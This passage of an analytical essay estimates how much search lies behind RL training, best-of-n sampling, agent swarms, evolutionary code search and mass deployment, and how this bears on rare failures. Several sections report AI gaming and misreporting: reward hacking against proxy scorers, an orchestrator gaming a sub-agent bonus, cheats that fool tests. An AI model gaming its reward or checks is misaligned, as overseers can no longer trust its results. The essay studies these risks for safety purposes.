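R1-Zero's accuracy on its competition benchmark rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the base policy had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, nine attempts per problem would have been enough to solve 77.9% of them. Real problems differ in difficulty, and repeated attempts help little with the hardest ones, so the true number is higher, but it may still be far smaller than the run's 5.3 million rollouts. When a test has a maximum score, most of a long search can go into making the model reliably solve problems it already solved fairly often.

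*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) made this measurement with unusual care for an image generator. The study compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, using 398 new prompts. The "exchange rate" is the smallest number of base-model images whose best is as accurate as one image from the trained model. It averaged 7.5 when the picker always chose a correct image if one existed. With a realistic picker, a second model that answered one yes/no question about each image, even 32 base-model images were not enough.

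The exchange rate of eight for the whole test combines two very different kinds of prompt. Four fifths of the prompts didn't specify a position, and for these the rate was about four. The rest did, such as by asking for one object to the left of another. For those prompts, people found a correct image among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the base model had missed in 128 attempts, and the base model solved only half of these when given 1,024 attempts. The exchange rate for some prompts is therefore in the hundreds or more.

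The equivalent number of draws for the same pair of models can also depend on the judge. The measured advantage was almost twice as large with an automatic judge similar to the one used in training as with human judges, partly because the automatic judge rejected more of the base model's correct images. The score used in training is the right one for measuring how strongly training selected, and human judgment is the right measure of how much users gained.

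Once the trained model beats every answer in the pool of base answers, any score-matching estimate beyond the pool's size depends on an assumption about the tail of the scores. Similarly, an estimator who sees no instances of a rare cheat in a million base samples knows only that its base rate is probably below a few in a million.

### Do base models catch up?

Studies of reasoning models usually give both models the same number of attempts. They report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If *m* recorded attempts include *c* successes, the standard estimate for that problem is

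pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the record all fail. With three successes in 256 attempts, pass@64 is 58%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) made the measure central to the debate. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them at larger *k*, and in the best-known plots had done so by *k* = 256. Many readers concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

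The finding holds for fewer models than its reputation suggests. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and required clear statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Only one model met that standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. The limit on answer length was part of the problem. With 8,000 tokens per answer, one base model ran out of room in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version in 12.2%, and every unfinished answer counted as wrong. The same problem would distort an exchange rate by making base draws look worse than they are.

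With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, Yang confirmed crossovers for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, between 11 and about 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no crossover. Yang also trained a small model with four variants of GRPO. All four resulting models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

The deficit comes from a small group of problems. Training helped with hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other zero times. By the formula for *n*, a trained attempt was equivalent to about 15 base attempts on the first problem and to none on the second.

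The crossing point in these studies is the number of attempts at which the trained and base models do equally well, with both given that many. If the curves cross at 200, then 200 attempts by the trained model are worth 200 by the base model, but one trained attempt may be worth ten base attempts, or a thousand. The crossing point is therefore different from effective n. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) confuses the two. It extrapolates the curves for a model that draws pictures by writing code, finds crossings between a million and 100 million samples, and concludes that the baseline would need about a million candidates to match what training achieved. But at those crossings the trained model would have as many candidates as the baseline. The baseline was also an early training checkpoint, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the whole run.

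Agents that act over many turns show a different pattern. Zhu and colleagues tested small trained agents on programming, tool use, database queries and a grid game, and found that they stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. When the number of turns was tightly limited, this advantage shrank or even reversed on some tasks.

Their explanation is that training taught the agents to recover from mistakes. When the trained agent and the base model were placed in the same situation, the trained agent chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in the grid game. Immediately after an error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Small differences in recovery rates multiply over a long task. If a task involves 20 errors, an agent that recovers from each one half the time will finish about once in a million attempts, while an agent that recovers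 90% of the time will finish in 12% of attempts. The first agent would need about 136,000 attempts to have the same chance of finishing at least once as the second has in a single attempt.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *KARL* (2026), a trained knowledge-search agent's single attempt matched the best of eight by its base model, and its best of two beat the base model's best of 16. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found one category of task in which the trained agent succeeded slightly less often than its base model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but was about four percentage points ahead at 64 attempts. Training had made the agent somewhat less reliable on these tasks but able to solve new problems.

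These experiments all stop at a finite number of attempts, so none shows that the base model would never catch up. But the 2025 result no longer supports a general claim that reinforcement learning has a small effective n. It fits short mathematics problems best, where a base model can reach the answer in a single response. Frontier laboratories now do much of their training on long agent tasks, where the exchange rate can grow with each additional step that must succeed.

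### One bit per episode

A separate argument limits how much a model can learn from its rollouts, regardless of how its scores change. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, every token provides information when a model learns from written examples, but an episode of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, provides little more than its score. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit, so R1-Zero could have learned at most about 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million rollouts.

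Thinking Machines Lab tested a consequence of this argument with LoRA, a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million parameters learned as well as an 8-billion-parameter model trained in full.

One bit is the maximum, and only a problem that the model passes half the time provides it. At a pass rate *p*, the average information in bits is

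*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

A pass rate of one in 1,000 gives about 0.011 bits per episode. *bits per sample* argues on this basis that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient until a model is already fairly good at a task. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also accounts for the length of modern rollouts, which brings the information gained on long tasks below one bit per million tokens.

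Some episodes provide far more information than the average. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, a success provides about 10 bits and a failure almost none. In *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of researchers' reactions to the argument, Rishabh Agarwal remarked that confirming a very rare good solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one. Susan Zhang objected that the one-bit limit comes from scoring only whole sequences, and that rewards for intermediate steps would lift it.

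The argument does limit how many separate things a model can learn from rewards. A run that yields 320,000 bits cannot teach a million unrelated yes-or-no facts. But singling out a one-in-a-billion behaviour takes only 30 bits, so the same run has enough information for about 10,000 such selections if none is wasted. Real training wastes most of the information, but this limit would keep effective n small only if training wasted nearly all of it.

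The amount of information also doesn't determine the size of a change. A single bit can determine which of two habits to reinforce, and the learning rate sets how strongly. Choosing an opening word takes a few bits, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, making the base model begin each answer with "Alright", as its trained version did, recovered 35% of the gain from training.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps. Ten steps of R1-Zero's size would provide at most 5,120 bits. The essay's explanation, which it calls speculative, is that these few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to it. The essay accepts that the shortage of bits is real and infers that reinforcement learning can only reach behavior close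 to what the model already does. A model could not learn language from scratch this way. The bounded-search objection then depends on whether harmful loopholes are also close to the model's existing behavior, and many of them probably are for a model that already knows how to program.

### What pretraining steps contribute

Pretraining takes far more optimizer steps than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took at least about 350,000, more than 30 times as many as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. These steps should not be counted as search, because each one only makes the actual next token of existing text more likely. The model proposes no alternatives for a task score to rank, and training treats a passage describing a clever cheat like any other text.

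Someone could still express the result in bits by choosing random tokens as the starting distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token takes 16.6 bits to specify. If a pretrained model needs 2 bits per token to predict ordinary text, a 1,000-token answer is about 14,600 bits from random tokens. Almost all of that distance comes from making the answer readable, and none of it from selecting for a high proxy score.

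Pretraining affects the estimate because it sets the base policy. A model that has read thousands of discussions of how programs can fool their tests may try such a trick once in 10,000 attempts, while a model that hasn't read them might try it once in a billion. The number of candidates is the same, but *p* is 100,000 times larger for the first model.

The boundary is less clear for *mid-training*, in which developers continue pretraining on material closer to the tasks they care about. If they train on unfiltered expert demonstrations, that again only changes the base policy. If they have a model attempt the tasks and keep the attempts that pass a checker, each discarded attempt should be counted as a rejected candidate, even though the final training step looks exactly like pretraining.

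## Counting the search done to answer one query

Search can continue after training, whenever a system generates several options for one request and keeps the best. These options come from the trained model, so the effect of this search multiplies that of training. If training has made a model's answers rank like the best of 1,000 samples from the base policy, the best of 16 such answers ranks like the best of 16,000 base-policy samples.

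### Whole answers and blocks of text

Candidates are easiest to count in best-of-n, because no answer builds on another. Relative to the same model and prompt, effective n equals the raw count of answers as long as the scorer distinguishes between them.

Published values of *n* vary widely. WebGPT used 64. According to figures quoted by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, AlphaCode, an early system for writing programs, had an accuracy close to 0% without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million (about 20 bits of selection). Such large searches gain little if the aim is just an answer that people prefer, because the best of 100 draws already beats a fresh draw about 99.0% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 99.9%.

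When a system selects block by block instead, each new block continues from the blocks already selected. The scorer then has to rate unfinished answers, ideally by predicting how good each one will be when complete.

Suppose an answer has ten blocks and the system writes four versions of each. It writes only as much text as four complete answers, but choosing among four options at ten points resembles choosing among 4¹⁰, or about a million, complete answers. Beirami and colleagues call the effective n exponentially larger for this reason. They also prove that the KL divergence is at most the number of blocks times the divergence for a single choice. Here the limit is 10 × 0.64, or 6.4 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,600 complete answers. The gain in practice is smaller still, probably because a scorer can't reliably tell from an opening how the answer will end. The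 tenfold saving they report would make this search worth about 40 complete answers.

### Parallel reasoning and teams of agents

Some commercial products have a slower, more expensive mode in which the model follows several chains of reasoning on one question at the same time. The chains don't build on one another, but they form a contest only if the system picks one of them by a score. In a majority vote, the score is agreement with the other chains, so adding chains makes a one-in-a-million answer less likely to win. If a model instead reads all the chains and writes a new answer, no chain wins. The new answer may be better than any of the chains, so the number of chains isn't an upper limit on effective n.

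The price of a mode that runs several chains per question gives a rough idea of how many it runs. A company that charges ten times its usual rate for the mode is unlikely to run many more than ten full-length chains per question. Even choosing one chain from a hundred would provide less than 7 bits.

Counting the agents in a team can make a search look much larger than it is. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes *Agent Swarm*, in which an orchestrator agent splits a task into different subtasks and gives each to a sub-agent. If a hundred sub-agents each look up a different company, their results combine into one candidate answer. The swarm scored 79.0% on wide searches, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and most of that gain probably came from gathering more information.

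Moonshot's training method is another reason to distrust a count of agents. Moonshot gave the orchestrator a bonus for creating sub-agents, which it could earn without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot therefore added a bonus for finished subtasks, and reduced both bonuses to zero as training went on.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of a search by a team of agents. A staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function linked to prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 sub-agents for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

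Two of the sub-agents developed the key ideas, and 13 supplied ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. So at most 45 of the 60 proposed any mathematics, and the 13 suppliers worked with the successful pair rather than competing with them.

The two sessions cannot be treated as 695 draws from one distribution. If they were, 650 independent failures would mean that each idea probably had less than a 0.5% chance of success, so 45 more attempts would have had at most about a one-in-five chance of producing a success. The second session more likely succeeded because it worked in much more depth. Its agents ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks, and reviewed one another's work.

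Some disclosures give only the time and money spent. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, finding, developing and verifying an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme took about 60 hours and $100,000 in fees, and a pair of agents found the key idea together. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, $100,000 would buy at most 2 billion output tokens. The true number is probably much lower, because the fees also cover the agents' rereading of their own files and messages.

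### Programs that evolve

Evolutionary program search needs relatively few candidates because nearly all of them build on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round it puts some high-scoring programs into a prompt, and a language model proposes a change to the code. A separate evaluator program runs and scores the changed code, and good results go back into the database. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions.

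Treating a few thousand samples as independent draws gives only 11 or 12 bits, which greatly understates this kind of search. Suppose the winning program is the product of 20 successive improvements, each the best of 150 attempts. That takes 3,000 samples, but effective n would reach 150²⁰, or about 10⁴³, if it multiplied perfectly from round to round. Real runs fall far short of this because improvements shrink as the score nears its limit. Nobody can measure the true effective n by sampling the original model that many times, so the number of successive improvements behind the winner is at least as informative as the number of samples.

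The count also depends on whether the evolved programs run searches of their own. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs that search for a mathematical object using random restarts or small local changes. If each of 3,000 programs tests a million objects, the evaluator ranks 3,000 programs but the whole run examines 3 billion objects. The number of programs is the right count for judging how unusual the code is. To judge whether the search would find a rare object that exploits a flaw in the score, the right count is the number of objects.

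Later systems try to get more from each sample. Sakana AI claims that its system, ShinkaEvolve, is orders of magnitude more efficient than systems that use thousands of samples. One of its methods is to reject new code that is too similar to earlier code. Programs rejected before scoring don't count as candidates, and the remaining candidates differ more from one another. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) evolves a program that improves a solution it receives, instead of one that produces a solution. On one mathematical inequality, a human-edited version of its program raised the best known bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.96102 to 0.96258.

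A similar loop produced the circuits described in The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. Claude wrote designs for quantum computers as Python programs, and an evaluator tested them and multiplied the number of qubits by the number of gates. That product fell by a factor of between 4.1 and more than 9,100. One of the harder tasks took 53 hours, but the published account doesn't give the number of designs.

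The evaluator's score is a proxy. It leaves out scheduling, error correction and the connections between qubits, and it is based on only a sample of inputs. A design that fails on a rare input could pass every correctness test, and a longer search would be more likely to find such a design. The search was also narrower than its length suggests. In early experiments Claude tended to use well-known approaches, so the researchers required it to develop several different ones in parallel.

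### Options dropped within a chain of reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers might compare buckets, a pump and a hose before it writes its plan for filling the cauldron. It could have chosen any of them, so they are candidates too. Someone who counts only finished answers would record one draw and miss this search.

Nobody can count these candidates well. A model may abandon one option after pages of work and another after half a sentence, and five variants of one idea could count as one option or five. The model may also rule out options without mentioning them. Each option's score is the model's own judgment, which it rarely writes down as a number.

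A count is possible when the model keeps a log. Engineer's Codex lists 31 explorations that Claude made in about an hour on a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which asks for a rule that splits a certain kind of network into three cycles. The first 14 explorations failed. In the fifteenth, Claude found a better way to describe the network, and in the thirty-first it produced a rule that worked in every case tested. The last attempt relied on what the earlier ones had revealed, so this was not best-of-31. Explorations 16 to 25 used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a solution and tends to keep the improvements, so each may have tested a very large number of arrangements.

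Without a log, the best available figure is usually the number of tokens. The 650 ideas and 60 sub-agents in the work on the Riemann hypothesis used 31 million output tokens altogether. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm for a standard logic problem that is faster than most computer scientists had thought possible. An internal Claude model found its core with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Dividing these totals by an assumed number of tokens per option gives an upper limit on the number of options:

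| Tokens per option | Algorithm for 3-SAT | Zeros on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000, a long attempt at a proof | 140 | 310 |
| 10,000, an idea worked out in detail | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| 1,000, an idea sketched in a page or two | 14,000 | 31,000 |
| 100, an idea mentioned and dropped | 140,000 | 310,000 |

For the 3-SAT algorithm, the range is 7 to 17 bits. Anthropic does not report the number of runs. If a hundred earlier runs of the same length had failed, the whole search would have been about a hundred times larger.

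Other 2026 results came with less information. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a general-purpose model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model had not been built to search through proof strategies. OpenAI released a shortened version of the model's reasoning but did not say how many attempts came before the proof. It later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. These success rates are more useful to an estimator than a count of attempts. For example, if a run of a certain length succeeds 10% of the time, seven runs have a better than even chance of at least one success.

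No one has published a count of the search behind November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, did not disclose how much computing he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. At ten tokens a line, writing it out once would take 170 million tokens, about 12 times the whole 3-SAT figure. Even from an exact token total, we could therefore learn little about how many ideas Claude tried and dropped.

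A more reliable approach is to compare pass rates with and without reasoning, ignoring what happens inside the chain. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time when it answers immediately and 60% of the time when it reasons first, one chain of reasoning is as likely to succeed as about 45 immediate answers, counting success as at least one correct answer. The method fails for the hardest problems, where the immediate answer is never right.

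### When more candidates make the answer worse

With a perfect scorer, more candidates always help. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculate by how much in a simple model where the task is to predict a number. The system draws *k* predictions from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and a judge picks the one closest to what it believes is the right answer. If the judge knows the truth, the expected squared error for large *k* is

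error ≈ (π*s*²/*k*²) × e^(Δ²/*s*²)

where Δ is the distance from the centre of the predictions to the truth. The error falls as 1/*k*² because the gaps between predictions near the truth shrink in proportion to 1/*k*. The nearest prediction therefore misses by about 1/*k*, and squaring gives 1/*k*². Doubling the number of predictions cuts the error to a quarter. The last factor makes hard problems expensive. If the truth is three standard deviations from the centre, the system needs 90 times as many predictions for the same error.

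If the judge is imperfect, a system that makes enough predictions will find one that matches the judge's estimate almost exactly, so its squared error approaches the square of the judge's error. Suppose the predictions are centred on the truth with standard deviation *s*, and the judge's estimate is off by 2*s*. A single prediction has an average squared error of *s*², while the one the judge picks from a very large number has a squared error of about 4*s*², so the search roughly quadruples the expected squared error.

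In the version of the model where the judge picks at random but favours high scores, Halder and Pehlevan found that the error keeps falling as *k* grows if the judge is nearly right, but starts rising past some best value of *k* if the judge is badly wrong. They saw the same pattern when small language models answered school mathematics problems and another model judged the answers.

This helps explain why long searches have worked so well in mathematics. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so a longer search does not favour false proofs, provided the checker has no bugs and the theorem is stated correctly. Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR quotes, found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. But where no program could check the answers, choosing among them by majority vote or with a reward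 model stopped improving after several hundred samples.

Quality can also fall, as Gao and colleagues showed for best-of-n in 2022. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

A small flaw at the top of a proxy ranking can make choosing among many drafts worse than writing just one. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the bottom 95% of answers, then falls steadily from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%. A single draft has an average quality of 0.475. Choosing the highest-ranked of six drafts raises the average to 0.72, the maximum for any number of drafts. With 31 drafts the average is slightly lower than for a single draft, and with 64 it is only 0.28.

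In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a flaw of this kind. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small model and scored them with another. They set the true score equal to this proxy score except in a top slice, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. As *n* grew, the true score of the winners rose and then declined. As a remedy, they tested choosing a response at random with a tunable preference for high scores. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of responses, this method gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples.

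The second experiment used flaws that arose in training. The true score came from an established reward model, and the proxies were much smaller models trained to imitate its preferences, in some cases from data with 25% label noise. The team scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some proxies produced the same rise and fall in the true score. Others disagreed with the true score so badly that it was best not to select at all. Finding the peak requires true scores for a sample of responses, so only someone who already has a more trustworthy judge can use the remedy.

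Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the top tenth of answers by proxy score have a true quality of 1 and the rest have a quality of 0.5. The exceptions are the answers in the top thousandth but below the top millionth, which are cheats worth 0. Average quality then rises from 0.55 for a single draft to 0.95 for the best of 30, falls to 0.02 for the best of 20,000, and rises again to nearly 1 for the best of 100 million. A developer who tested this system with up to 30 drafts would see only improvement.

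## Counting repeated use by people and agents

The search for one answer ends when the system returns it, but the same model also answers billions of other queries. Most of those answers are exposures, meaning chances for a rare behaviour to occur without being selected for. The number of exposures determines how often rare behaviours should turn up. When people and companies keep some outputs and drop others, they are selecting, so those outputs should be counted as candidates.

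### Users and messages

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese recap of its developer conference. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the same number as weekly users, and more than 100 million paying customers, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

The best message counts are older and come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAI's own records. Users on consumer plans sent 2.63 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 3.7 per user per day. The figure OpenAI announced that summer, repeated in Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, was higher, at over 3 billion a day, probably because it also covered business plans.

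If 1.2 billion users each send 3.7 messages a day, the total is about 4.4 billion. The true number for late 2026 is probably higher, because use per person has been growing. Daily messages rose almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, while weekly users rose about 3.5-fold over roughly the same period. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布其 AI 模型触达全球超 10 亿活跃用户和 200 万家企业* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people send about 50% more messages a day six weeks after signing up. If the average for all users has also risen by 50% since 2025, the total is about 6.6 billion messages a day.

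Google announced in its summary of August 2026 that a billion people a month were using its Gemini app. Meta reported more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) gives both numbers and points out that they aren't comparable with ChatGPT's, because OpenAI counts weekly users and its rivals count monthly ones. Someone who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but appears in only about one weekly count in four. Many people also use several of these products, so adding the totals would count those people more than once.

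The number of users is a poor guide to how much Anthropic's models are used. *Най-бързо в историята* (2026) quotes an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Claude had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. One such customer may run more queries than thousands of people using chat.

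### From tokens to tasks

Businesses mostly use a model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests, and providers measure this traffic in tokens. Google's APIs processed 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). That was four times the rate a year earlier, and up from 22 billion in the previous quarter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* (2026). The third-quarter rate equals 46 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

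The conversion is simple:

tasks = tokens processed ÷ tokens processed per task

The divisor is hard to estimate. One of the few public records of heavy agent use comes from the developer Peter Steinberger, whose team of three ran about 100 of OpenAI's Codex coding agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) reports that the agents used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests in 30 days, or about 79,000 tokens per request and 2,500 requests per agent per day.

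Most of those tokens were probably text the model had already processed, because an agent typically sends the whole history of its task with every request. If a task takes 100 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million in total.

The table divides Google's 46 trillion daily tokens by several possible task lengths.

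| Assumed task | Tokens processed | Tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| A short question and its answer | 1,000 | 46 billion |
| A question about a long document | 20,000 | 2.3 billion |
| One agent request of Steinberger's average size | 79,000 | 580 million |
| An agent task of 100 such requests | 7.9 million | 5.8 million |

The highest estimate is about 8,000 times the lowest. Real traffic mixes short questions with long agent tasks, and short questions make up most of the count even if agents use most of the tokens. If half of the tokens went to short questions and half to agent tasks of 100 requests each, Google's models would handle 23 billion questions and 2.9 million agent tasks a day.

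The right count depends on the behaviour. For example, we can estimate how often agents delete files they should have kept by multiplying the probability per task by the 2.9 million tasks. Using the number of requests instead would overstate the result a hundredfold.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough estimate of how many tokens it processes. Steinberger's $1.3 million bill works out to $2.16 per million tokens, and he estimated that without a faster, more expensive mode it would have been about $300,000, or $0.50 per million. At those average prices, Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 would pay for between 1.3 and 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month. But those are OpenAI's prices for one unusual customer, and at $5 per million the estimate drops to about half a quadrillion a month. Anthropic's traffic is therefore probably within a factor of a few of Google's API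 traffic.

Counts of agent sessions are harder to find. LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in February 2026 that weekly Codex users had more than tripled since the start of the year, but he gave no total. Even with a total, we could not work out the number of sessions, because a few people can run many agents. Steinberger's three-person team ran about 100 around the clock.

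### How often a rare behaviour should appear

The formula for independent draws applies to exposures too. With *N* exposures and a probability *p* for each,

P(at least one occurrence) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

and the expected number of occurrences is *Np*. At 3 billion messages a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion per message should occur three times a day on average. The chance of at least one occurrence on a given day is 95%, so about 18 days a year would pass without any. At 4.4 billion messages a day, the average rises to 4.4.

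The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and approximate the formula by *Np* = 1. The expected number is one, but the chance of at least one harmful output in a day is only 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

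Some queries are riskier than others, but this does not change the expected number of occurrences as long as *p* is the average over all queries. Uncertainty about the model is a bigger problem because it affects all users at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model never shows the behaviour and a 10% chance that it does so once in 100 million messages. The average probability is still one in a billion, and the expected number is still three a day. But the behaviour will most likely never occur, and if it does, it will occur about 30 times a day. Putting the average into the formula would give a misleading 95% chance of at least one occurrence in a day, when the actual chance is about 10%.

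A developer can try to measure a behaviour's probability *p* before release. The chance that the behaviour appears in none of *N* test cases is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. If the behaviour appears in none of the *N* cases, the developer can rule out any rate above 3/*N* with 95% confidence.

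| Clean test cases | Highest rate not ruled out | Occurrences a day at that rate, in 3 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 9 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 900 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 |

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion therefore takes as many test cases as there were daily messages to ChatGPT in 2025. The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*N*.

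### Forecasting from a smaller test

A pass/fail test doesn't distinguish a query that almost produced a harmful answer from one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, recovers some of this lost information by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the share of the model's answers to that query that show the behaviour. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000, the query may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, but a single try would almost certainly record a pass.

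The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of *n* queries will reach. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to larger numbers of queries. In terms of the original probabilities, −ln *Q*(*n*) then shrinks as a power of *n*.

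For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 485 million (−ln *Q* = 20), and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of about one in 3.3 million (−ln *Q* = 15). Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.75, so at 100,000 queries it would be 8.4, a probability of about one in 4,600. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries would therefore make the top query about 700 times as likely to elicit the behavior.

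The researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and giving them to two Claude models and their base models. They calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, so they didn't need to sample millions of answers. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

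Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the successful 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of these probabilities were tiny.

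Fitting a bell curve to all the scores worked less well than fitting a line to the highest ten. The bell curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates because they make a model look safe to release.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query is answered once. This is the exposure formula with a different probability for each query. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. The combined chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

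The method did better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. The experiment sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and forecasts of whether its elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time.

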